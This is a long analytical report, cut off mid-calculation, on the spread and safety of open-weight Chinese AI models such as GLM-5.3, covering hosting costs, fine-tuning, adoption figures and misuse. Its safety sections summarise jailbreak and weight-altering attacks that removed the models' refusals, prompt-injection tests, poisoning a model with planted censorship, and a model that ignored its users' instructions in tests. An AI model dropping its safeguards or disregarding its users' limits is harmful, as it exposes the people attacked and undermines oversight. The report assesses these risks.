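| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug. 2026 | 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB | Six RTX 5090 cards |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug. 2026 | 753 billion | 1,508 GB | 365–467 GB | A workstation with 512 GB of memory |
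| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Data-centre servers |

The strongest open models are now too large for home computers. In 2022, a hobbyist could run GLM-130B on four gaming cards. GLM-5.3, compressed to a similar degree, would need 12 to 15 of Nvidia's newer RTX 5090 cards, which cost more than $25,000 in total. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* ("GLM-5.3: open weights, 217 GB minimum"), lists a version that uses only about 2.3 bits per weight, but says the compression clearly reduces quality. An Apple workstation with 512 GB of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, can just about load the 467 GB version, leaving 45 GB for everything else. Cornelißen concludes that the model is practical for hosting companies and firms with their own clusters, but not for a developer's desktop computer.

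Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, is larger still. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-weight model. Like most of the biggest open models, it is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This greatly reduces computation but not the memory needed to run the model, because the next token may use different experts.

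Large models are much cheaper to share than to own because a hosting company can keep one copy of the weights in memory and answer many customers at once, while a private server may sit idle for most of the day. GLM-5.3 takes up 467 GB, which fits on eight 80 GB chips. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips cost $384 a day. The model costs $0.68 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, so a company would have to run about 565 such tasks a day before its own server became cheaper, assuming the server could keep up and cost nothing to maintain.

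In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run small open models as good as the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's July 2025 update of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. The Qwen model was slightly worse on graduate-level science questions, scoring 71% against o1's 75%.

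Epoch AI warns that developers more often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. A lag of eight months can also mean a large difference in ability. GPT-5 came out about a week after the Qwen update and scored 69 on the same index. The estimate predates all 2026 models, so the lag for home hardware may well have changed.

### Hosting companies

Developers can use many open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes their requests to model providers. In July 2026, its five most-used models by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenRouter's customers were running these models on providers' computers, although they could have downloaded the weights.

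An open model can be widely used without being downloaded often, because a hosting company needs to download it only once to serve any number of people. Xiaomi released the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that by January the model accounted for 27.2% of the tokens that OpenRouter's leading open models processed, but had no comparable number of downloads.

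Public weights make a hosting company's customers more independent, though less so than if they ran the model themselves. They still have to trust the company with their data, but they can move to another host without changing models, and a large customer can eventually buy its own servers.

Z.ai still has some control over the largest hosts. GLM-5.3's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, but it has an extra clause for companies that sell access to models and make more than $10 billion in 12 months. They have to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence.

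Companies that run open models themselves often struggle to move from trying one to relying on it. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of those using open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Developers commonly complained about deployment, scaling, upkeep and the cost of infrastructure, but few complained about the models' performance.

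In large enterprises, the share of closed-model users with a model in production rose to 73%, while the share for open models was about the same as in small firms. SlashData blames immature tools, inferring that money and expertise aren't the problem because large enterprises have both. Another possibility is that large enterprises have stricter legal and security reviews, which would slow down open models in particular. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

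### Adapting a model

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running it. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and 12 for the more precise copies and running averages that the training program keeps.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses

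*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. *W* contains 16.8 million numbers, but *B* and *A* contain only 131,072 between them, or 0.8% as many. Because *W* doesn't change, the program can store it in 4 bits. If the corrections amount to 1% of the model's *N* weights, training needs roughly

0.5*N* + 16 × 0.01*N* = 0.66*N* bytes

instead of 16*N*, about 24 times less.

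The table applies this to a typical small job, in which the model goes three times through 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total. It uses the usual rule of six operations per token for each weight in use, and assumes A100 chips run at 30% of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour.

| Model | Memory to train all weights | Memory with LoRA | Chip-hours | Computing cost |
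|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 128 GB | 5 GB | 2 | $4 |
| Qwen-72B | 1,150 GB | 48 GB | 19 | $38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10,700 GB | 440 GB | 10 | $20 |

These rough figures leave out intermediate results, which can add many gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts models like R1 also usually run less efficiently, so the R1 job could easily cost several times as much. Even so, a gaming card can handle the smallest job, and anyone who can afford to rent a server for a few hours can run the largest.

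Good training examples can cost much more than the computing. If a person earning $30 an hour needs five minutes to write and check each one, 10,000 examples cost $25,000. Some changes take far fewer examples, and Naseh and colleagues planted censorship about Taiwan in a small Qwen model with 30 examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. Teaching a model a large body of new knowledge, such as a language it handles poorly, usually takes much more text and computation than LoRA on a small data set.

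People have adapted Chinese models many thousands of times, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined.

Lambert and Brand measured how each month's new derivatives were divided among base models. They followed about 1,500 leading language models and counted a derivative only if its uploader had named one of these as its base and it had more than five downloads. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%.

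Neither source counts GLM and DeepSeek derivatives separately for 2026. But Lambert and Brand put Chinese models' share of new derivatives at 70% in February, only one point above Qwen's share. If both figures have the same denominator, all other Chinese families, including GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, together made up about 1% of new derivatives that month. The strongest Chinese models are therefore not the ones people adapt most. Qwen comes in many small sizes that fit on cheap hardware, while Z.ai and Moonshot are known for very large models.

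The counts also exaggerate how much useful work people have done. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and many derivatives must be experiments that nobody else used. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filter.

Some people adapt models mainly so that others can run them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, repackage and fine-tune the big developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Another intermediary, Unsloth, began publishing the compressed versions of GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai released the weights.

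Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from about 70% to 37%. This shift is good evidence that publishing weights has spread the ability to adapt models, although most of these developers still start from a model that a large company paid to train.

### Training a new model

By the same arithmetic, the 15-million-token job on Qwen-72B cost $38, while pre-training that model on three trillion tokens would have cost about $7.7 million, excluding salaries, data and failed runs. The ratio between the two costs, 200,000 to one, is the ratio of their token counts.

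Published work can reduce the cost of those failed runs. GLM-130B's developers needed more than 30 trials to find a stable design, and a laboratory that reads their notes can skip many of those trials. Along with Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot published its technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, software that a new laboratory could spend months writing and debugging.

Training data is much harder to get. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that none of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. A laboratory starting from scratch has to collect and filter trillions of tokens. It can use an existing open model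 to help write or sort the data, which sometimes amounts to distillation.

A laboratory can also skip most of pre-training and continue from someone else's weights. GLM-5.3 shows how much this might achieve. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and later training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on hardened software, from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Other laboratories could download GLM-5.2 in June and start from almost the same point, but they lacked Z.ai's methods and data for that training, and the people who had developed them.

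A published model can save a newcomer from repeating old experiments, but the newcomer still has to pay for the computing power needed to run new ones and compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that presumably went to answering customers' requests, but training and experiments also cost a great deal.

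### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN has announced humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter Arabic model built from the weights of China's MiniMax-M3. It was further pre-trained on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text, over twice the total number of tokens used to train GLM-130B. HUMAIN reports an average score of 89.37% on seven Arabic benchmarks, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*.

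But HUMAIN's announcement, carried by GDN Online, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". MiniMax, a Chinese company, evidently did much of the work, so HUMAIN looks more like a customer than a new laboratory learning to make models. Middle East AI News reports that HUMAIN plans to publish the weights under MiniMax's licence. Other Arabic-speaking developers could then adapt the model without commissioning their own.

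South Korea took nearly the opposite approach. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI had finished last, but Digital Today says the deciding factor for Naver Cloud, which had not, was whether its model was built "from scratch".

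Naver had used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. These networks turn pictures and sounds into numbers a language model can work with, and SemiAnalysis notes in Naver's defence that they are separate from the language model itself. Reusing them was sensible engineering, but it counted against Naver because the government was paying for independence from foreign technology as well as for good scores.

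SemiAnalysis also says the Korean results suggest that training a decent model from scratch "may be cheaper than most think". LG AI Research had already shown that it could compete with Chinese developers on small models. Its 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on the graduate-level science questions in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, three points more than the updated Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Some organisations outside the United States and China can therefore train good models, but it is much less clear that Chinese weights are the reason. LG is a large company, and the Korean programme had public money and penalised the reuse of weights. Its teams could still read Chinese papers and use openly available training software, which may have saved them more than the weights would have.

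Singapore's language programme is closer to what supporters of open weights have in mind, but it adapted an existing model, Qwen3, rather than training a new one.

### What the adoption figures count

Most claims about the success of Chinese open models rest on Hugging Face download counts. These figures vary widely because researchers count different things.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs, counting at most one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. More than half of the downloads went to models from individual users and international groups, to which the study assigned no country. The figures include image, speech and video models as well as language models.

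Hugging Face itself reported a much higher figure in March 2026, with Chinese models making up 41% of downloads over the previous year. The later period probably explains part of the difference. Different ways of crediting repackaged copies may explain some of the rest, since a compressed Qwen model can be credited to Alibaba or to the person who uploaded it.

Lambert and Brand counted cumulative downloads of language models only. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million, or about 82% of the Chinese total. These figures are less exact than they look, since Lambert and Brand give the total for all the models they followed as 2.04 billion in one place and over 3 billion in another, without explaining the difference.

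Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Widely used software for running models automatically downloads OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's 2022 models, each time programmers test the software, so that model still looks popular. Longpre and colleagues correct for this in some of their figures by counting only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. But a bank that copies a model to its own servers and uses it every day for a year may count as one download, and downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, aren't counted.

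Small models, those below 10 billion parameters, also account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. Across all models on Hugging Face, the median size was 406 million parameters in 2025, about a fifteenth of ChatGLM-6B. China's lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence of how many people use models near the frontier.

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* is better for that purpose because it ranks models by the work they do, measured in tokens processed through its service. In the week to 22 November 2026, the total was 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the top nine models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. A year earlier, the weekly total was 7 trillion, and one Chinese model was in the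 top nine.

But OpenRouter's data cover only requests sent through its own service. They leave out ChatGPT and other consumer apps, developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, cloud platforms, and companies that run models on their own servers. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the data for similar reasons, and because the platform favours models that developers can't easily get elsewhere.

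Token counts also give cheap, routine work the same weight as difficult work. Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* ("Chinese models first in usage for 30 weeks running, DeepSeek top for five"), reports that OpenRouter's customers spent the most on Anthropic's Claude models in most kinds of task. In coding, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which processed more tokens than any other model, received 5.2%.

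Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report, published in July 2026, found that open models "power roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but earn 4% of the revenue. The report drew on the SlashData survey and a large set of OpenRouter data, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. If the figure of one third comes from OpenRouter, it describes use by that platform's customers, not AI use in general. The revenue figure doesn't measure how much people benefit from open models, since a company that runs a free model on its own servers pays the model's developer nothing. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

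### Which abilities have spread

The ability to adapt small and medium-sized models has spread most clearly. Adapting them costs little, the tools are free, and tens of thousands of people have done it. Anyone with a good gaming computer can also run small models. For the largest models, people have mainly gained a choice of hosting companies, and only organisations with their own servers gain the full independence that open weights are supposed to allow.

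There is little evidence that publishing weights has created many new laboratories able to pre-train competitive models. Publication removes only the smaller costs of building such a model. In the best-documented case from Saudi Arabia, the Chinese developer delivered the model itself. People who start by adapting Qwen or GLM may still go on to found or staff such laboratories, as some users of earlier open models may have done, but download counts don't measure this.

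Better data could answer much of the question. Hosting companies and cloud platforms could publish monthly token counts for each open model by customer country. This would show who uses the large models, which download counts and OpenRouter data cannot. For derivatives, counting those still in regular use after six months would be more informative than counting uploads.

Testing whether open weights lead to new laboratories would require a yearly list of every organisation that pre-trains a model above a fixed amount of computation, say 10²⁴ FLOP (slightly less than Qwen-72B used), with a record of what each started from. The claim that publishing weights leads more organisations to build models would gain support if the list grew mainly in places where developers had first worked with open weights, but money would be the better explanation if it grew mainly where governments and large companies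 were already spending heavily, as in South Korea.

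## Do safeguards survive publication, and has misuse followed?

A criminal can train away an open model's refusals with the same cheap fine-tuning that a hospital might use to adapt the model to its own records. GLM-130B's developers had not trained it to refuse any requests, although they did check it for bias and abusive language in 2022.

### Safety in 2022 and 2023

Zeng and colleagues relied on public tests, including CrowS-Pairs, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the social group they mention. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so a model with no preference would score 50%. GLM-130B scored 65.8%, GPT-3 67.2% and OPT-175B 69.5%. The real difference is probably larger, because GLM-130B's figure is a plain average of nine categories, such as race and age, while the other two figures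 give more weight to the categories with more pairs. With the same weighting, GLM-130B would score about 63%. Nationality was the only category in which it did worse than both other models.

GLM-130B was also better than GPT-3 and OPT-175B at recognising hate speech. When continuing passages of web text, it produced toxic language less often than GPT-3, although both models' output was more toxic when the opening passage was more toxic.

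These tests cover harm a model might do to people who use it innocently. The team did not test whether GLM-130B could help someone break into a computer or make a weapon. Such a test would probably have found little ability to help, given the model's low MMLU scores. The only barriers to deliberate misuse were the application form and the licence.

Developers added refusals to their chat models in 2023. The Baichuan 2 paper describes one of the larger efforts. Baichuan filtered violent, pornographic and hateful pages out of the training text. Ten specialists with experience in internet security then guided 50 annotators in attacking an early version of the chat model. They produced about 200,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, which the company used to train the model to respond safely. Baichuan's own safety test covered insults, discrimination, illegal content, health, financial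 privacy and "sensitive topics", categories similar to those used in social media moderation. The papers on Baichuan 2, Qwen and Yi report no tests of whether the models could give real help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

All three companies also published base versions of their models, which had been through pre-training but not the later safety training. Anyone who wanted a model without refusals could download one of those.

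### What comes with the download

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights or run them as separate programs around the model. Only the safeguards in the weights come with a download, and some of those don't last.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What happens in a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training text | Weights | It stays until someone trains the model on that material |
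| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Weights | The user can remove it |
| Training the model to ignore hostile instructions hidden in emails or web pages | Weights | The user can remove it but has no reason to |
| Screening requests and answers | Provider's servers | It is gone unless the user adds a filter |
| Watching for suspicious use and closing accounts | Provider's servers | It is gone |

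According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Such a restriction works only on computers that Z.ai controls.

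Whoever runs a downloaded model has to supply the safeguards that the provider otherwise would. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among them. A careful company can do all this, and a hosting company can screen its customers' requests much as Z.ai does. Since most people use the largest open models through hosts, such screening could stop a lot of casual misuse, but it can't stop an attacker who rents a server and runs the model there.

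Trained refusals are easy to remove because they change which requests a model answers but leave most of its knowledge in place. Perplexity showed this for political censorship by retraining R1, and researchers and hobbyists have removed safety refusals from many open models.

The third row of the table covers a safeguard that users want to keep because it protects them. An assistant that reads someone's email may come across a message telling it to forward their passwords, and developers train models to ignore such instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this type on GLM-5.2, picked the best one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open models against attacks that a program adapted to it, though not as long as the closed American ones. A year earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones.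 Chinese developers can evidently improve this kind of safeguard, and publishing the weights doesn't undo the improvement.

### GLM-5.2: openly malicious requests and ordinary-looking ones

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals in July 2026. It wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then repeated the requests with 30 publicly available jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and its answers tended to contain less useful detail than those it gave without a jailbreak.

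The result was very different when CAISI gave the model tasks instead of questions. In ten tasks from ExploitBench, the model received a vulnerable version of part of the Chrome browser and had up to 300 steps to build an attack on it. It refused none of them. Ten tasks on one piece of software is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none in ten. But The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also never refused SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

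GLM-5.2's refusals seem to have depended more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work requested. Z.ai's choice is understandable because security professionals build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that always refused would be useless to them. But an attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose may face no safeguard.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer about a pathogen would count against the model's safeguards even if it helped no one. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

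The comparison with American models reflects filters as well as training. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on, and GLM-5.2 as a downloader would run it, with no added filter. This is the right comparison for judging which model a criminal would prefer, but it doesn't show how well GLM-5.2 is protected on Z.ai's own service or how an American model would behave without its filters. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

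### GLM-5.3: Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether users could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused when asked outright to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues then tried three simple ways around the refusals in a simulated setting, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran each of the three techniques 50 times. The least effective one used only wording that a customer of any chat service could type, and it worked on GLM-5.3 64% of the time. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The other two techniques, which need more control than Anthropic gives its own customers, worked 92% and 100% of the time.

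The most effective technique was altering the weights, which cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing. It reduced GLM-5.3's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, without worsening its performance on science questions. Vonk reports that other people had put modified versions online within days of the release, so an attacker might not have to pay for this step.

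Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Only the first technique allows a direct comparison, and Claude did refuse there. The other two require access to Claude that Anthropic does not give. Those two therefore show the advantage of keeping weights private, but not whether Anthropic trains refusals better than Z.ai does. If Claude's weights leaked, its refusals might be just as easy to remove.

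Anthropic, which sells a competing product, ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. It describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" but, as Vonk points out, omits Z.ai's two weeks of safety testing before publishing the weights. Still, the report's main finding is believable. Two organisations that don't sell models, CAISI and SaferAI, had already found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2, and it would be surprising if two weeks of hardening had solved a problem that nobody else has solved for open weights.

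How much a missing safeguard matters depends on what the model can do, and GLM-5.3's published scores vary with the scoring method. On ExploitBench, Anthropic counted only complete exploits and reported a 12% success rate. In an assessment that month, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, gave credit for partial progress and reported 61.1%. The best American model scored 100% by that method. On a second test, ExploitGym, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 9.4% and the best American model 44.4%. GLM-5.3 was therefore well behind the frontier, but it could do things no open model had done before. In another Anthropic test, it took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

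An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, for about $20 at Z.ai's prices. An expert chose the targets in both cases, so these sessions are better evidence of how much time the model saves a professional than of what a beginner could do with it.

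Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, so even honest users can't be sure that an agent with hacking skills will stay within the limits they set.

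### Recorded misuse

Attackers have used Chinese open models, most clearly in a case that predates the GLM-5 series. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. The program sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and ran the commands the model returned, rather than carrying a fixed list. Those commands gathered documents and information about the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

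The model contributed little. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, and APT28 had been breaking into government networks for years without a language model. The attackers did not need to remove any safeguards, because a request to list the files on a computer looks harmless. They also used Hugging Face's hosted service, which could have cut them off, rather than running the weights themselves, so a closed model might have served them about as well.

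Other reports are vaguer. In February 2025 the security company Check Point described criminals using DeepSeek and Qwen models to develop programs for stealing data and to send spam. This is evidence that criminals were interested, but it doesn't show how many victims there were or whether other tools would have worked just as well.

The most serious documented cases involve a closed model. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude in a campaign of theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations, and that a group it considered Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 targets. Saxe bases much of his warning about GLM-5.2 on such cases. If criminals did this with a model whose provider was monitoring its use, they could presumably do it with a private copy of a similarly capable model. That is a reasonable inference, but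 not direct evidence of misuse. The same is true of the claim by security researchers in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible.

These cases don't show that people misuse closed models more than open ones, because no provider can report what someone does with a private copy of GLM-5.3. Investigators who find the damage may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used.

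The best opposing evidence has the same problem. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

How much the absence of reported attacks weakens the case depends on how often such attacks come to light. Suppose each serious attack had a 10% chance of being publicly traced to the model within that time. The chance of hearing about none of *n* attacks would then be 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% for ten attacks, so ten could easily have gone unnoticed, but only about 0.5% for 50. The 10% is only a guess, and a lower figure would allow for more hidden attacks. Still, the absence of reports is evidence against the most alarming prediction, a large and immediate wave of attacks. It is much weaker evidence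 about the following year, because criminals need time to build a new tool into their work and investigators need months to publish what they find.

Attackers have used Chinese open models in a few publicly documented cases, with modest effects, and no serious attack was publicly traced to GLM-5.3 in its first weeks. The claim that these models have made large attacks much easier rests on laboratory tests. Those tests are good evidence of what the models can do against real software, but weaker evidence of how many criminals will use them, since stolen passwords and deceptive emails still work and cost almost nothing.

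### Help for defenders

Z.ai points to the flaws GLM-5.3 found before anyone could exploit them. The company's public ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says 1,097 were of medium to high severity and some were about 40 years old. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says the service could give companies a cheaper way to find hidden weaknesses.

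The count comes from Z.ai and, like Project Glasswing's, doesn't show how many users have installed fixes. The list averages nine flaws per project, which is a lot of work for a project run by a few volunteers.

The ledger is also a weaker argument for publishing GLM-5.3 than it looks, because Z.ai found these flaws with its own copy of the model and could have offered OpenVuln without releasing the weights, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Publication helps defenders whom no company has approved, who can't send their code to someone else's servers, or who can't afford the closed models.

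Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. The model was useful for the same reason that it did badly in SaferAI's test. It does technical work on attacks regardless of who requests it or why. A stricter model would have refused to help Hugging Face as well as some criminals. The provider of a closed model can relax its rules for defenders it has vetted, but downloaded weights include no way to verify who is using them.

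This is one real case with a clear benefit, and no one has documented a comparable case of harm from GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. But the comparison is uneven, because successful attacks are less likely to become public. Attackers have every reason to hide them, while defenders have every reason to publicise their own successes.

Epoch AI's work on Firefox gives a better idea of where attackers might gain an advantage over defenders. No criminal is known to have used GLM-5.3 to turn published patches into attacks, and Mozilla can respond by delivering patches sooner after publishing them. This is much harder to do for hospital equipment and factory controllers, which often go months without updates.

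### Safeguards that might last

If anyone can remove refusals, a lasting safeguard has to limit what the model can do. The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

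The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats and about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times better than earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge a model has already learned.

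Those earlier methods have a poor record. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two methods that had been reported by their inventors to resist retraining. Small changes in how the attacker trained the model defeated both. Filtering should be harder to undo because the attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, not just uncover what it already knows.

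But training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs less than $100 in rented computing at $2 per chip-hour. A much larger model would cost more to retrain, but still little for a well-funded group. Any protection filtering gives against such a group comes mainly from the difficulty of finding enough of the right text and knowing what to do with it.

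The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their prompts, for instance by a search tool. A stronger model would presumably use it better, and might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. Nobody has shown that filtering protects a model the size of GLM-5.3 as well as it protected these small ones. Filtering also does nothing about the unfiltered models that are already public.

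Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. Dangerous biology is covered in a fairly distinct specialist literature that most users don't need. Attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing it, so filtering that knowledge out would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

A developer can still decide how much hacking practice to give a model. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so the difference between them comes from later training of this kind. If Z.ai had published a version without this training and kept the stronger model for its partners, attackers would have had to recreate the training, which is far harder than removing refusals. Defenders would have lost access to the stronger model, and the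 published version would still have been somewhat dangerous, since GLM-5.2 was already good at hacking.

Before releasing an open model, developers can at least measure how much protection their safeguards will provide afterwards. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open models it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and found that it remained less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. This is a much better test for an open model than counting refusals, because it measures the version that a determined attacker would end up with. However, the result goes out of date, because new training methods and tools can make the same weights more capable than the developer found them to be.

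## Can governments or developers slow the spread?

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once others have copied them, so attempts to slow the spread have to come earlier. Governments can limit the chips a laboratory trains on, the owners of stronger models can try to stop the laboratory from training on their outputs, and the laboratory can hold back the finished model. In 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls, American companies tried to block Chinese developers from copying their models, and Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private for two weeks.

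### Chips, bought and rented

Tsinghua and Zhipu finished training GLM-130B in July 2022. Three months later the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chip they had used, Nvidia's A100. The rule scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is

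312 × 16 = 4,992,

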